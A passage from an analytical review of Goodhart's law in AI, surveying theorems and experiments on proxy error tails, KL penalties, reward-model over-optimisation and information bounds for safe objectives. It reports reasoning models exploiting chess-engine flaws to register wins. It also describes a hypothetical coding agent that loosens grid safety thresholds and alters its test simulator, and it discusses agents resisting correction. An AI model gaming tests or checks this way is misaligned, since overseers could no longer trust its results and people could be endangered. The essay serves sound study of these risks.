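A power-law error has a different effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every error is at least 0.1 and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)⁴. The proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.987, so it looks excellent.

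| Proxy threshold | Share of outcomes selected | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 3.3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 81 million | 0.53 |

To score above 2, a perfect outcome needs an error above 1 and a worthless one needs an error above 2, which is 16 times less likely. To score above 100, the perfect outcome needs an error above 99 and the worthless one needs an error above 100, which is almost as likely. At high scores, the proxy therefore stops distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected true value returns to what it was without selection.

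They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, it may be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). For the proxy in the table, the rule means stopping at the top 16%. That is too cautious, because even a perfect measure would give the top 16% an average true value of only 0.92, while the top 3.3% by this proxy average 0.95.

When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1 if the goal has the thicker tail and becomes negative if the error does. It can take very strong selection for the correlation to become negative. In one numerical example, the harm begins only when the agent selects about one outcome in four million.

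*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of these results for independent errors. If the error's tail meets slightly stricter conditions than being heavy, and is sufficiently thicker than the true value's tail, the expected true value returns to its original average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

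Returning to the average can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the average outcome. In the power-law example, the whole distribution of true values returns to its starting point, not just the mean. If one outcome in a million kills everyone before selection, about one in a million does so after extreme selection. If the process generates random arrangements of atoms, nearly all of which contain no living people, then returning to the average means extinction. The theorem doesn't specify which starting distribution is appropriate.

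### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, since a proxy may be least reliable where outcomes are worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the true value has no lower limit, and the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. The errors differ only in having a slightly thicker tail for worse outcomes. As the proxy is optimised harder, the highest scores come increasingly from terrible outcomes, and the expected true value falls without limit.

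Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the dependence between the true value G and the error ξ in more detail. In one case, G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the expected true value is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that a is greater than b, which guarantees that true value rises with the threshold whatever the covariance. The correlation between M and G among the selected outcomes still falls to zero, but they call this form of Goodhart's law "benign" because true value keeps rising.

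Without that assumption, true value can fall without limit even when every tail is light. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4. But the measure in this example is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a developer who tested it on ordinary outcomes would reject it.

In the second case, the true value is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the true value is small. Selection drives the average true value towards 0, its minimum. With one choice of parameters, a threshold of 100 reduces the average from 1 to about 0.0001. The decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what happens with independent errors. So the thickness of the tail isn't enough to predict how much harm a proxy does.

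Such errors may come from feedback between a system and its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown. Their proxy for the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction, but the candidate that scored highest on the proxy produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. They present this as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real systems.

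### Penalties for departing from a base model

Developers who train language models from human feedback usually penalise the model for moving away from the base model, the version they started with. The usual measure of this distance, in nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to output x. The training objective is the expected reward minus λ × D, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

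Kwa and colleagues examine whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward, and for normal errors it does. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(M/λ) and rescales. If G and ξ are independent, the part of this factor that comes from the error doesn't change the distribution of G. If G is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected value becomes 1/λ, so weakening the penalty from λ = 0.5 to 0.1 raises that value from 2 to 10. Kwa and colleagues state the general result for all light-tailed errors, but exponential errors are an exception. If these errors average 1, the objective has no maximum when λ is 1 or less.

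A penalty on KL divergence from the base model can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because a policy can then raise its average reward a lot with very little divergence. Suppose the base model's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that its average is 1.5. A new policy could raise the share of outputs that score above 1,000 to 1%, which increases the average to 16.5 at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead raised the share that score above a million to 1 in 100,000, the average would again be 16.5, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. With a normally distributed reward of variance 1, the same gain of 15 would require at least 112.5 nats.

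Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has as high an average reward as you like while diverging as little as you like from the base model. If the true value has a light tail, the average true value of a policy that close to the base model can be only slightly higher than the base model's. They call this combination of high reward and almost no improvement in true value "catastrophic Goodhart". A chatbot trained this way would give answers about as good as before.

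The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under the usual objective, it is more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, and true value may grow too. They think failure is more likely if developers cap the divergence. Developers could prevent the problem by capping the reward, but then a trading agent, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

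Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score text in place of human raters, to find out which case applies. One had 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other had 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a language model did too, but its scores for random text were ambiguous.

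They then searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best example they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search could easily have missed a stronger example. The tests also measured rewards rather than errors, and the two distributions can have different tails.

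### Measurements of over-optimisation

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured how true value changes as a proxy is optimised more strongly, using small Markov decision processes that a computer can solve. They generated grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random processes with up to 512 states, and several other types. For each one, they drew two reward functions at random, used the first as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

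As optimisation pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent discounted future rewards more heavily. The number of states made no significant difference. Most drops were small, and in follow-up experiments on random processes, the fitted average drop was about 3% or less of the gap between the worst and best policies.

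The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. They mixed the true objective with random numbers, which isn't how developers choose a proxy, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

Karwowski and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a region with flat sides. An optimiser moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a side, then slides along it. Suppose the region is a rectangle with x from −4 to 4 and y from −1 to 1, the proxy is 2x + y, and the true reward is y − 0.3x. Starting at (0, 0), the optimiser moves to (2, 1), where the true reward has risen to 0.4. It can't raise y further, so it slides to (4, 1), and the true reward falls to −0.2.

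They prove that an agent can avoid such a drop by stopping early if its designers know an upper limit on the angle between the two reward functions. In this example the angle is about 80°, and with that figure as the limit, their rule stops the agent at (2, 1). If the designers wrongly believed the angle was at most 60°, the rule would let the agent continue. Even with a correct limit, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

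In a 2022 study of language models, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, because human ratings are expensive. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. They then optimised text for each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

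Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score closely followed

- d(a − b × d) for the best of n answers;
- d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. The first formula came from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

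The first formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting score at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses all its gains at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at its peak. If selection peaks at 3 nats, or about 55 answers, it does no worse than the initial model until about 440,000 answers. An operator who could see the gold score would therefore have plenty of warning.

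These results seem to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured, since independent, light-tailed errors should not make the true score fall. They think the true score falls because errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, whose true value is between −1 and 1. If those errors vary more than the true values do, nearly all the highest-scoring outputs are mediocre. Expected true value then can't exceed 1 in the limit, even though the errors average zero at every true value.

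*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

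### What the measurements offer the quantitative version

The curves relate true value to the amount of optimisation and the quality of the proxy, as a quantitative version of the hypothesis must. They show that a better proxy can withstand more optimisation.

However, a divergence threshold in nats for one method would not apply to another, let alone to an agent that acts in the world. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than selection to achieve the same gain, so they advise against using divergence to compare methods.

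The range of optimisation is also short. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is about 16 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, so an error that affects one answer in a billion would probably never appear. The fitted formulas describe the data but don't establish what happens at the extreme, because they fall to minus infinity, which is impossible for scores of a finite set of texts.

The curves might also fail once models can manipulate a proxy deliberately, as Gao and colleagues warned. They expected their own models to be too weak to do so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes later experiments in which researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

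Most importantly, the worst outcome in these experiments is a bad answer or a badly played maze. Since none of the outcomes involves anyone dying, data on how the scores fall can't show the point at which people would die, however much of it is collected.

### From unknown errors to loss of control

*Take Goodhart Seriously* tries to join such results into a single argument. It reasons as follows:

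1. A trained system never does exactly what its developer wants.
2. Nobody can know the tail of the resulting error, because nobody can write down the true objective.
3. Harmful over-optimisation is therefore a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI.
4. Such systems also acquire reasons to preserve themselves and resist correction, so continued optimisation leads to loss of control.
5. Developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

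The third step is the weakest, because not knowing which tail an error has is no evidence that it has a harmful one. The paper also argues that harm is avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, and that this is unlikely when the error can grow in many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain.

The theorems it cites don't support that requirement. An exponential error has a thicker tail than a goal confined between 0 and 1, yet harder selection does no harm in that case. Having many sources of error doesn't produce a heavy tail either. The sum of 100 independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, is a normal error with a standard deviation of 10, which is larger but still has a light tail. Heavy tails can come from errors that multiply each other or from feedback, but someone would have to show that AI systems have errors of this kind.

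The paper could instead base its third step on dependence, since errors that are worst for bad outcomes can do harm without any difference in average size. It could also base that step on another route to harm it mentions, a proxy that omits something people value. Either would be a better basis than ignorance about tails, but each needs its own evidence.

The fourth step goes beyond these models. A fall in expected true value could mean only that answers become tedious, and M = G + ξ does not represent an agent that resists correction. The paper takes the idea that an agent would resist correction from work on instrumental convergence, so its conclusion is open to the same doubts about whether the usefulness of power leads to catastrophic power-seeking.

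The call for a limit could still be justified as a precaution, since people often leave a margin when they can't locate a danger. But if nobody can find the breaking point in advance, as the paper also claims, it is unclear how a developer would choose the limit or tell whether current systems are already past it.

### How the models fare against the conditions

| Condition | True value plus error | Sampled decision processes | Language-model training |
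|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy aim (NC0) | Arguably | No | Yes, for producing text |
| Non-primitive concepts (NC1) | No | No | Yes |
| Alterable environment (NC2) | No | No | No |
| Extinction outcome (NC3) | Under one interpretation | No | No |
| Fallible restrictions (NC4) | No | No | No |
| Formal solvability (FS) | Yes, for simple distributions | Yes | Partly |

The equation M = G + ξ is meant as a crude description of any imperfect measure, though researchers often choose the distributions because they are easy to analyse. True value, G, is one of the model's two basic quantities, so the model fails NC1. It also has no environment for an agent to alter. A modeller can let very low values of G represent extinction, but must then justify the probability assigned to those values and the assumed behaviour of the error at them.

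Karwowski and colleagues generated their processes at random to cover a wide range, not to describe a particular situation. They attach rewards directly to states, and nothing in the grids can be taken apart.

Language-model training comes closest to meeting NC1. Its basic elements are tokens, and no rule about tokens defines a good answer. Kwa and colleagues also represent text generation reasonably accurately, with each step adding a token and the reward depending only on the finished text. But the agent can change only the text, and their model contains no reader whom the text could influence. The penalty for diverging from the base model is part of the training objective, so no output can tamper with it.

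Formal solvability is only partial. Kwa and colleagues give an exact formula for the best penalised policy, but applying it requires comparing an astronomical number of texts. Gao and colleagues trained their models without any proof that the results were near-optimal, so some text may have an even higher proxy score, and its gold-model score is unknown.

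## A model that measures how much information a safe objective needs

An imperfect proxy might still be safe if its designer puts enough information into it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower limit on how many bits that takes when an agent optimises the proxy as hard as possible. The result covers every proxy that carries too little information, whereas Cross and colleagues proved that some nearly correct proxies are catastrophic.

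### What the designer tells the agent

The agent chooses a policy π, and the environment ρ produces an outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). An outcome can be a whole history, such as every request, log entry and test result that a coding agent ever sees. The true reward r* scores each outcome between −1 and 1, and the proxy r̂ also scores outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives "consequentialist" because the score depends only on what happens, not on what the agent did to bring it about.

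The designer knows something about r* but has to write the proxy without knowing the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so the model represents unlimited optimisation.

Marklund and colleagues measure the designer's effort by the mutual information I(r*; r̂), which is how much the proxy r̂ reduces uncertainty about the true reward r*. If r* is equally likely to be any of eight functions and the proxy reveals which one, the mutual information is 3 bits. If the proxy narrows the choice to two, the mutual information is 2 bits. A fixed-length message from the designer to the agent needs at least as many bits as the mutual information.

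Information alone doesn't make a proxy safe. The proxy −r* contains all the information about what people want, but an agent that maximises it brings about the worst outcome it can.

### Two baselines for catastrophe

An uninformed policy is one that contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor. V₀ is the highest expected true reward that any uninformed policy achieves. Marklund and colleagues think of it as the value of the designer's starting point, before anyone has deployed an AI.

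An uninformed reward is a goal that contains no such information, pursued by an agent that knows the environment completely. V̄ is the expected true reward from the best goal of this kind, and σ̄ is its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal to rearrange the world until it is unrecognisable, so they have in mind cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is far above them.

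Performance is catastrophic if the agent's expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. The expectation is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. If each outcome is worth either 0 or 1 and V† is 0.5, a design process that turns out well 49% of the time counts as catastrophic.

The two baselines can have very different values. Suppose a robot has 1,000 policies and can reach 100 outcomes. Under 901 of the policies it lies on the floor, which is worth 1. Each of the other 99 leads to a different disaster, worth 0. A random policy has an expected value of 0.901. But an agent with a random goal is equally likely to prefer any of the 100 outcomes, so its expected value is only 0.01. The values differ because most policies lead to the same harmless outcome, and only a competent agent can reliably find the exceptions.

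### The lower limit

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Let p be the greatest attainability of any outcome, after averaging over the environments that the designer considers possible. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
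- The true reward is independent of what the agent can attain.

If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)). This is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, which describe coins that land heads with probability x and y.

Suppose p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits, and the proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits. That is about 291 kilobytes, or roughly 50,000 words of plain text. A person's judgement that one answer is better than another conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such judgements would need at least 2.33 million of them.

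With the threshold still at 0.5, other values give very different results:

| Greatest attainability p | Baseline term | Least information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 233 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 740,000 bits (92 kilobytes) |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits (291 kilobytes) |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² | 19 million bits (2.4 megabytes) |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion bits (291 megabytes) |

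The requirement grows a thousandfold if every outcome becomes a thousand times harder to attain, but only about eightfold if the baseline term becomes ten billion times smaller, falling from 0.01 to 10⁻¹².

### Why the requirement multiplies

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case. Every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and 1% are safe. Each outcome also has a random label from 1 to a million. The environment selects one label, and the agent can attain only outcomes with that label.

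The designer doesn't know which label the environment will select, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest under each label has to be a good one. Naming an outcome that is certain to be safe takes log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. If the outcome only has to be safe half the time, 2.33 bits can be enough. Because the rewards are independent, information about the outcomes under one label doesn't help with any other. The designer therefore needs at least 2.33 bits for each of a million labels, and using more bits on some labels and fewer on others doesn't reduce the total. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes long enough that the agent can probably attain one of them.

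The general proof ranks outcomes by their proxy scores. On average, no outcome occurs with probability above p, so even in the best case the agent's results are spread evenly over the top 1/p outcomes. The agent can reach the threshold only if those outcomes are much better on average than randomly chosen ones. The proof then adds up the information needed to pick out that many good outcomes.

### From kilobytes to millions of terabytes

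Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent. One history of everything the agent will observe might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of histories.

This estimate is based on the number of bits needed to specify one particular outcome in full, but the theorem counts the bits needed to identify any safe outcome. If half of all outcomes are safe, one bit is enough, however long each outcome's description is. For D to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

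Safe outcomes could be that rare if an outcome were any string of characters, because nearly all strings are gibberish. But if a computer always writes its logs in the correct format, most of the gibberish cannot occur, whatever the agent's goal is. The relevant figure is the share of safe outcomes among those that an agent with an arbitrary goal would bring about, which may be far larger.

If a perfect proxy would be safe, a designer never needs more information than a complete description of the true reward contains. An estimate that a safe objective needs a million terabytes therefore implies that people's preferences contain at least that much information. The theorem's first assumption makes this condition easy to meet, because it treats the value of every outcome as a separate fact.

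But preferences can have a simple structure even when the number of outcomes is vast. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, and the designer cares about only one of them. Naming that feature takes 10 bits and makes the proxy perfect, even if each individual outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The theorem doesn't apply here, because outcomes that share the feature have the same reward. Human values are surely more complicated than this (premise A1), but that doesn't make the values of similar outcomes independent.

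### When outcomes resemble each other

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove another theorem that partly addresses it. They sort outcomes into known groups and assume that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and that different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the greatest attainability of any group. They doubt that real rewards ever follow this pattern exactly, and leave other kinds of resemblance to future work.

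The requirement would be much lower if groups of outcomes were much easier to attain than single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the environment involves no chance and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to attain than any one of them.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose every outcome includes a serial number of 20 binary digits, which the environment fixes and the designer can't predict or influence. There are 1,048,576 possible numbers, so no outcome has an expected attainability above about one in a million. If nobody cares about the number, we can group outcomes that differ only in it. The agent can then attain any group, if nothing else prevents it, because each group includes an outcome with the number the environment fixed. With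 a baseline term of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, the requirement is 2.4 million bits if we treat every outcome separately and 2.3 bits if we group them. The requirement therefore depends on whether the unpredictable details of the world matter to people.

The paper's main example has the same difficulty. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy objective rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent the shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

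Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer could rule out this failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. That may be true, but an instruction not to loosen the thresholds rules out an enormous number of histories at once. How hard the designer's task is therefore depends on the number of independent kinds of failure, which is much harder to estimate than the number of histories.

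### Whether the gap contains the conclusion

The model assumes a large gap between V̄ and V₀. In the simple case, Marklund and colleagues just require that a policy is more likely to be safe than an outcome is. They also pair every policy with a different attainable outcome. Because both lists are infinite, 90% of policies can be safe while only 1% of attainable outcomes are. If the lists were finite and paired this way, the two shares would be equal. A finite model needs many policies that lead to the same few outcomes, as in the example of the robot on the floor.

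The proof of the lower limit doesn't use V₀. Without a gap, the same formula would still hold for any threshold above the baseline term, but an agent that fell short of the threshold might do no worse than an uninformed policy. The theorem therefore establishes how much information is necessary to reach the threshold, and the assumed gap is the reason to call falling short a catastrophe.

Assuming a low V̄ means assuming that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal does terribly by human standards. That is close to assuming the limit version of the hypothesis for goals that have nothing to do with what people want. The theorem adds to this by extending the conclusion to goals that do contain information about what people want. For example, 1,000 bits of such information can raise the expected true reward to at most 0.014 when attainability is one in a million and the baseline term is 0.01.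 This extension relies on the independence of rewards, so the doubts about that assumption also apply to it.

The gap also depends on what the agent does when it is indifferent. When several outcomes are equally good by its proxy, the model makes it choose the one that comes first in a fixed list of outcomes, so an agent that values everything equally brings about an arbitrary outcome. If it instead chose from a fixed list of policies, it would do as well as an uninformed policy, and in the simple case the gap would close. Kovarik and colleagues count the indifferent agent as an exception to Extinction-level Goodhart's law, but in this model the tie-breaking rule makes that agent cause a catastrophe.

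Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later criticised the idea of using an agent with an unrelated goal as a baseline, because it relies on "nonobvious facts about the environment". They say they used such a baseline in an early version of the other paper. The replacement has two reference values:

- Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent.
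- Orthogonal value is the value of a history drawn from the simplest possible distribution, independently of people's preferences.

Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. In one example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and people have already brought it close to the square they want. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 is halfway between them. In Minecraft, a simple distribution might produce random blocks or empty air where people had built a city.

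This definition assumes nothing about what an optimiser does. The claim that an agent with an unrelated goal would push value down to the orthogonal level is therefore separate and still needs a proof.

The later paper also gives reasons to doubt that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. People have already improved the world to suit themselves and would keep doing so without the agent. Evolution has adapted them to conditions on Earth, so they need oxygen and live where it is plentiful. What an agent can attain from the present state of the world may therefore reveal something about what people want. If attainable outcomes tend to be good, a safe proxy needs less information, and if all attainable outcomes were safe, it would need none. But the dependence could make the problem worse if good outcomes are harder to attain than bad ones.

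### Limited optimisation and a changing objective

The lower limit applies only to objectives that score outcomes. A rule that tells the agent to follow the best uninformed policy achieves V₀ using only what the designer knew about the true reward at the start. Kovarik and colleagues use "goal" broadly enough to include such rules, so the theorem covers a narrower class than their hypothesis. Marklund and colleagues focus on outcomes because they think the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. For example, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

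They also prove that limited optimisation of such an objective can be beneficial, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". The agent chooses a probability for each policy to maximise λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. If the model is finite and those policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true reward above V₀, however few bits the designer can send.

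The proof uses a proxy equal to c × r* plus normally distributed noise, so the proxy carries very little information about r* when c is small. At λ = 0 the agent achieves V₀. A little optimisation helps, because as λ rises from zero the expected true reward at first increases at a rate of c times the average variance in true value among the uninformed policies.

The improvement can be tiny. If c is 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1, the expected value for the robot with 1,000 policies rises from 0.901 to about 0.9012 when λ is near 0.06. It falls to about 0.013 as λ grows without limit. A developer who already has a proxy also can't use the theorem to find the right λ. The proof therefore doesn't fully support the paper's statement that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes".

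Marklund and colleagues note that constraining an agent also limits the good it can do. They suggest that the agent could instead keep learning about people's preferences after deployment, from feedback, from questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and from the environment. In the simple case, if the designer could wait until the environment had selected a label, a message of only about 7 bits would identify a safe outcome under that label, because it would not have to cover the other 999,999 labels.

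Most of the information is therefore needed because the objective must be fixed in advance. Continual updating avoids this only if the agent lets people change its objective and doesn't manipulate what they tell it. The model doesn't include the possibility that an agent resists changes or manipulates feedback.

Many current AI systems stop learning once deployed. According to Marklund and colleagues, these systems do not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective, though some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did. The paper leaves it to future work to determine when these systems are safe, which weakens its claim that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces.

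### How the model fares against the conditions

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy aim (NC0) | Arguably | The model is an attempt to describe a capable AI with an imperfect objective, but its independence assumptions are crude |
| Non-primitive concepts (NC1) | Yes | No outcome has a label that tells the designer it is safe, and identifying a safe one takes information |
| Alterable environment (NC2) | By assumption | Outcomes have no parts to dismantle, and the effects of disruption appear only in the assumed gap |
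| Extinction outcome (NC3) | Under one interpretation | Outcomes with low reward can represent extinction, though the paper's own example is a blackout |
| Fallible restrictions (NC4) | As worded | The designer writes the proxy without knowing the environment (NC4.4), but the model contains no restriction that could fail |

The model meets NC1 in an extreme form, because the theorem's first assumption allows the safe outcomes to have nothing in common except being safe. In the real world, by contrast, people recognise many different outcomes as safe for the same reason.

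Marklund and colleagues' theorem can hold in models that are not formally solvable, because the proof never solves for the agent's best policy or describes what the agent does. The proof uses only the independence assumptions, the limit p on how likely any outcome can be, and the fact that the agent's results depend on the proxy and on what is attainable.

The values of p, V̄ and V₀ have to come from outside the model. To show that a random goal would do much more harm than a random policy in a particular environment, a modeller has to find out what strong optimisation does there, which they would otherwise have to do by solving the environment.

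## The trade-off between realism and tractability

A modeller who wants results about the real world has to include more of its detail, and each addition tends to make the model harder to solve. Population biologists faced the same trade-off in the 1960s, and philosophers of science have argued about it since.

### Generality, realism and precision

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) argues that a faithful model of several interacting species might require 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to people.

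Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise, but argued that no manageable model could be as good as possible in all three ways. Biologists had responded differently:

- Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured what mattered to one species over a short period and made accurate predictions about that species.
- Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. Their equations were general and gave exact results, but left out things like time lags, in the hope that the errors would cancel.
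- Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they could predict which of two populations would be more varied, but not by how much.

Work on proxies divides in a similar way. Gao and colleagues fitted curves that are precise and realistic for the language models they measured, but not for other agents. Marklund and colleagues calculate an exact number of bits for a wide range of environments by treating the values of different outcomes as unrelated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume little more than that utility rises with every attribute. They predict that utility will eventually fall below a given level, but not when.

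Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that the three qualities need not conflict. In one of their examples, a population of size N grows at a constant rate, dN/dt = rN. Adding a term for crowding gives dN/dt = rN + αN². They count the second equation as more general because it includes the first as the case where α is zero. If crowding matters, the second equation is also more realistic.

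In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) accepted that a modeller can improve a poor model in every way at once. The trade-off begins only when the available models are so good that improving one quality means giving up some of another. Levins added that extra detail can make a model less realistic. For example, plants need nutrients, but a model that includes only zinc and magnesium wrongly implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

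Nobody has shown that models of AI risk have reached that limit. For example, a modeller can add extinction outcomes to the board with destructible squares without adding any states. The limit can also move, as it did when better algorithms made poker solvable. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* similarly treats another modelling trade-off as highly dependent on context, not as a strict theoretical limit.

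Kovarik describes encountering this trade-off while trying to model proposals for making AI safe. In models simple enough to analyse, a proposal would work, but so would ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is easier to use. Models rich enough for RLHF to fail were usually too complicated to analyse. Kovarik found some exceptions, but they made no attempt to represent reality.

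### What an unrealistic model can teach

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes several kinds, including idealised and minimal models. An idealised model deliberately simplifies or distorts something, as when a physicist assumes a plane without friction. Sometimes the physicist can add the friction back later, but other distortions are so basic that removing them would destroy the model. A minimal model is so simple that some philosophers deny it represents anything. Defenders of minimal models say they can still explain how a real system behaves if the model and the system belong to a class of systems that behave alike on a large scale, whatever their details. Critics doubt that this works unless the model and the system have something in common.

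An exploratory model can show how something could happen. For instance, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey doesn't accurately describe any real population, but it reproduces a familiar pattern and gives ecologists a starting point for better models. *Probing Possibilities* (2019) argues that many models are only loosely connected to any real system, so it is misleading to think of all models as simplified descriptions.

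Cross and colleagues show how an agent could agree with people in almost every test and still rank the worst possible state highest. This refutes the claim that close agreement guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that the failure happens. Showing that would require evidence that real training produces such errors and that nothing else prevents the harm. Likewise, a simple model in which a proxy does no harm shows only how optimisation could be safe.

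Unlimited optimisation power is also an idealisation. On one account in the encyclopedia, scientists can apply conclusions about an ideal limit to real cases only if real behaviour approaches the ideal behaviour as conditions approach the limit. A frictionless plane passes this test, because a ball rolls further as the surface gets smoother. But suppose that true value is 6p − p² at power p, as in the earlier example. Raising p from 1 to 2 brings the agent closer to unlimited power, but true value rises from 5 to 8, away from the disaster at the limit. A correct proof about the limit could therefore still be a poor guide to agents of moderate power.

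### When several false models agree

Levins suggested comparing several models that make different simplifications. If they all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In Levins's phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) argues that the main purpose of Levins's 1966 article was to justify using many idealised models in this way.

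Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where

- r is the rate at which prey multiply without predators;
- m is the rate at which predators die;
- a is the rate at which predators catch prey;
- b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into more predators.

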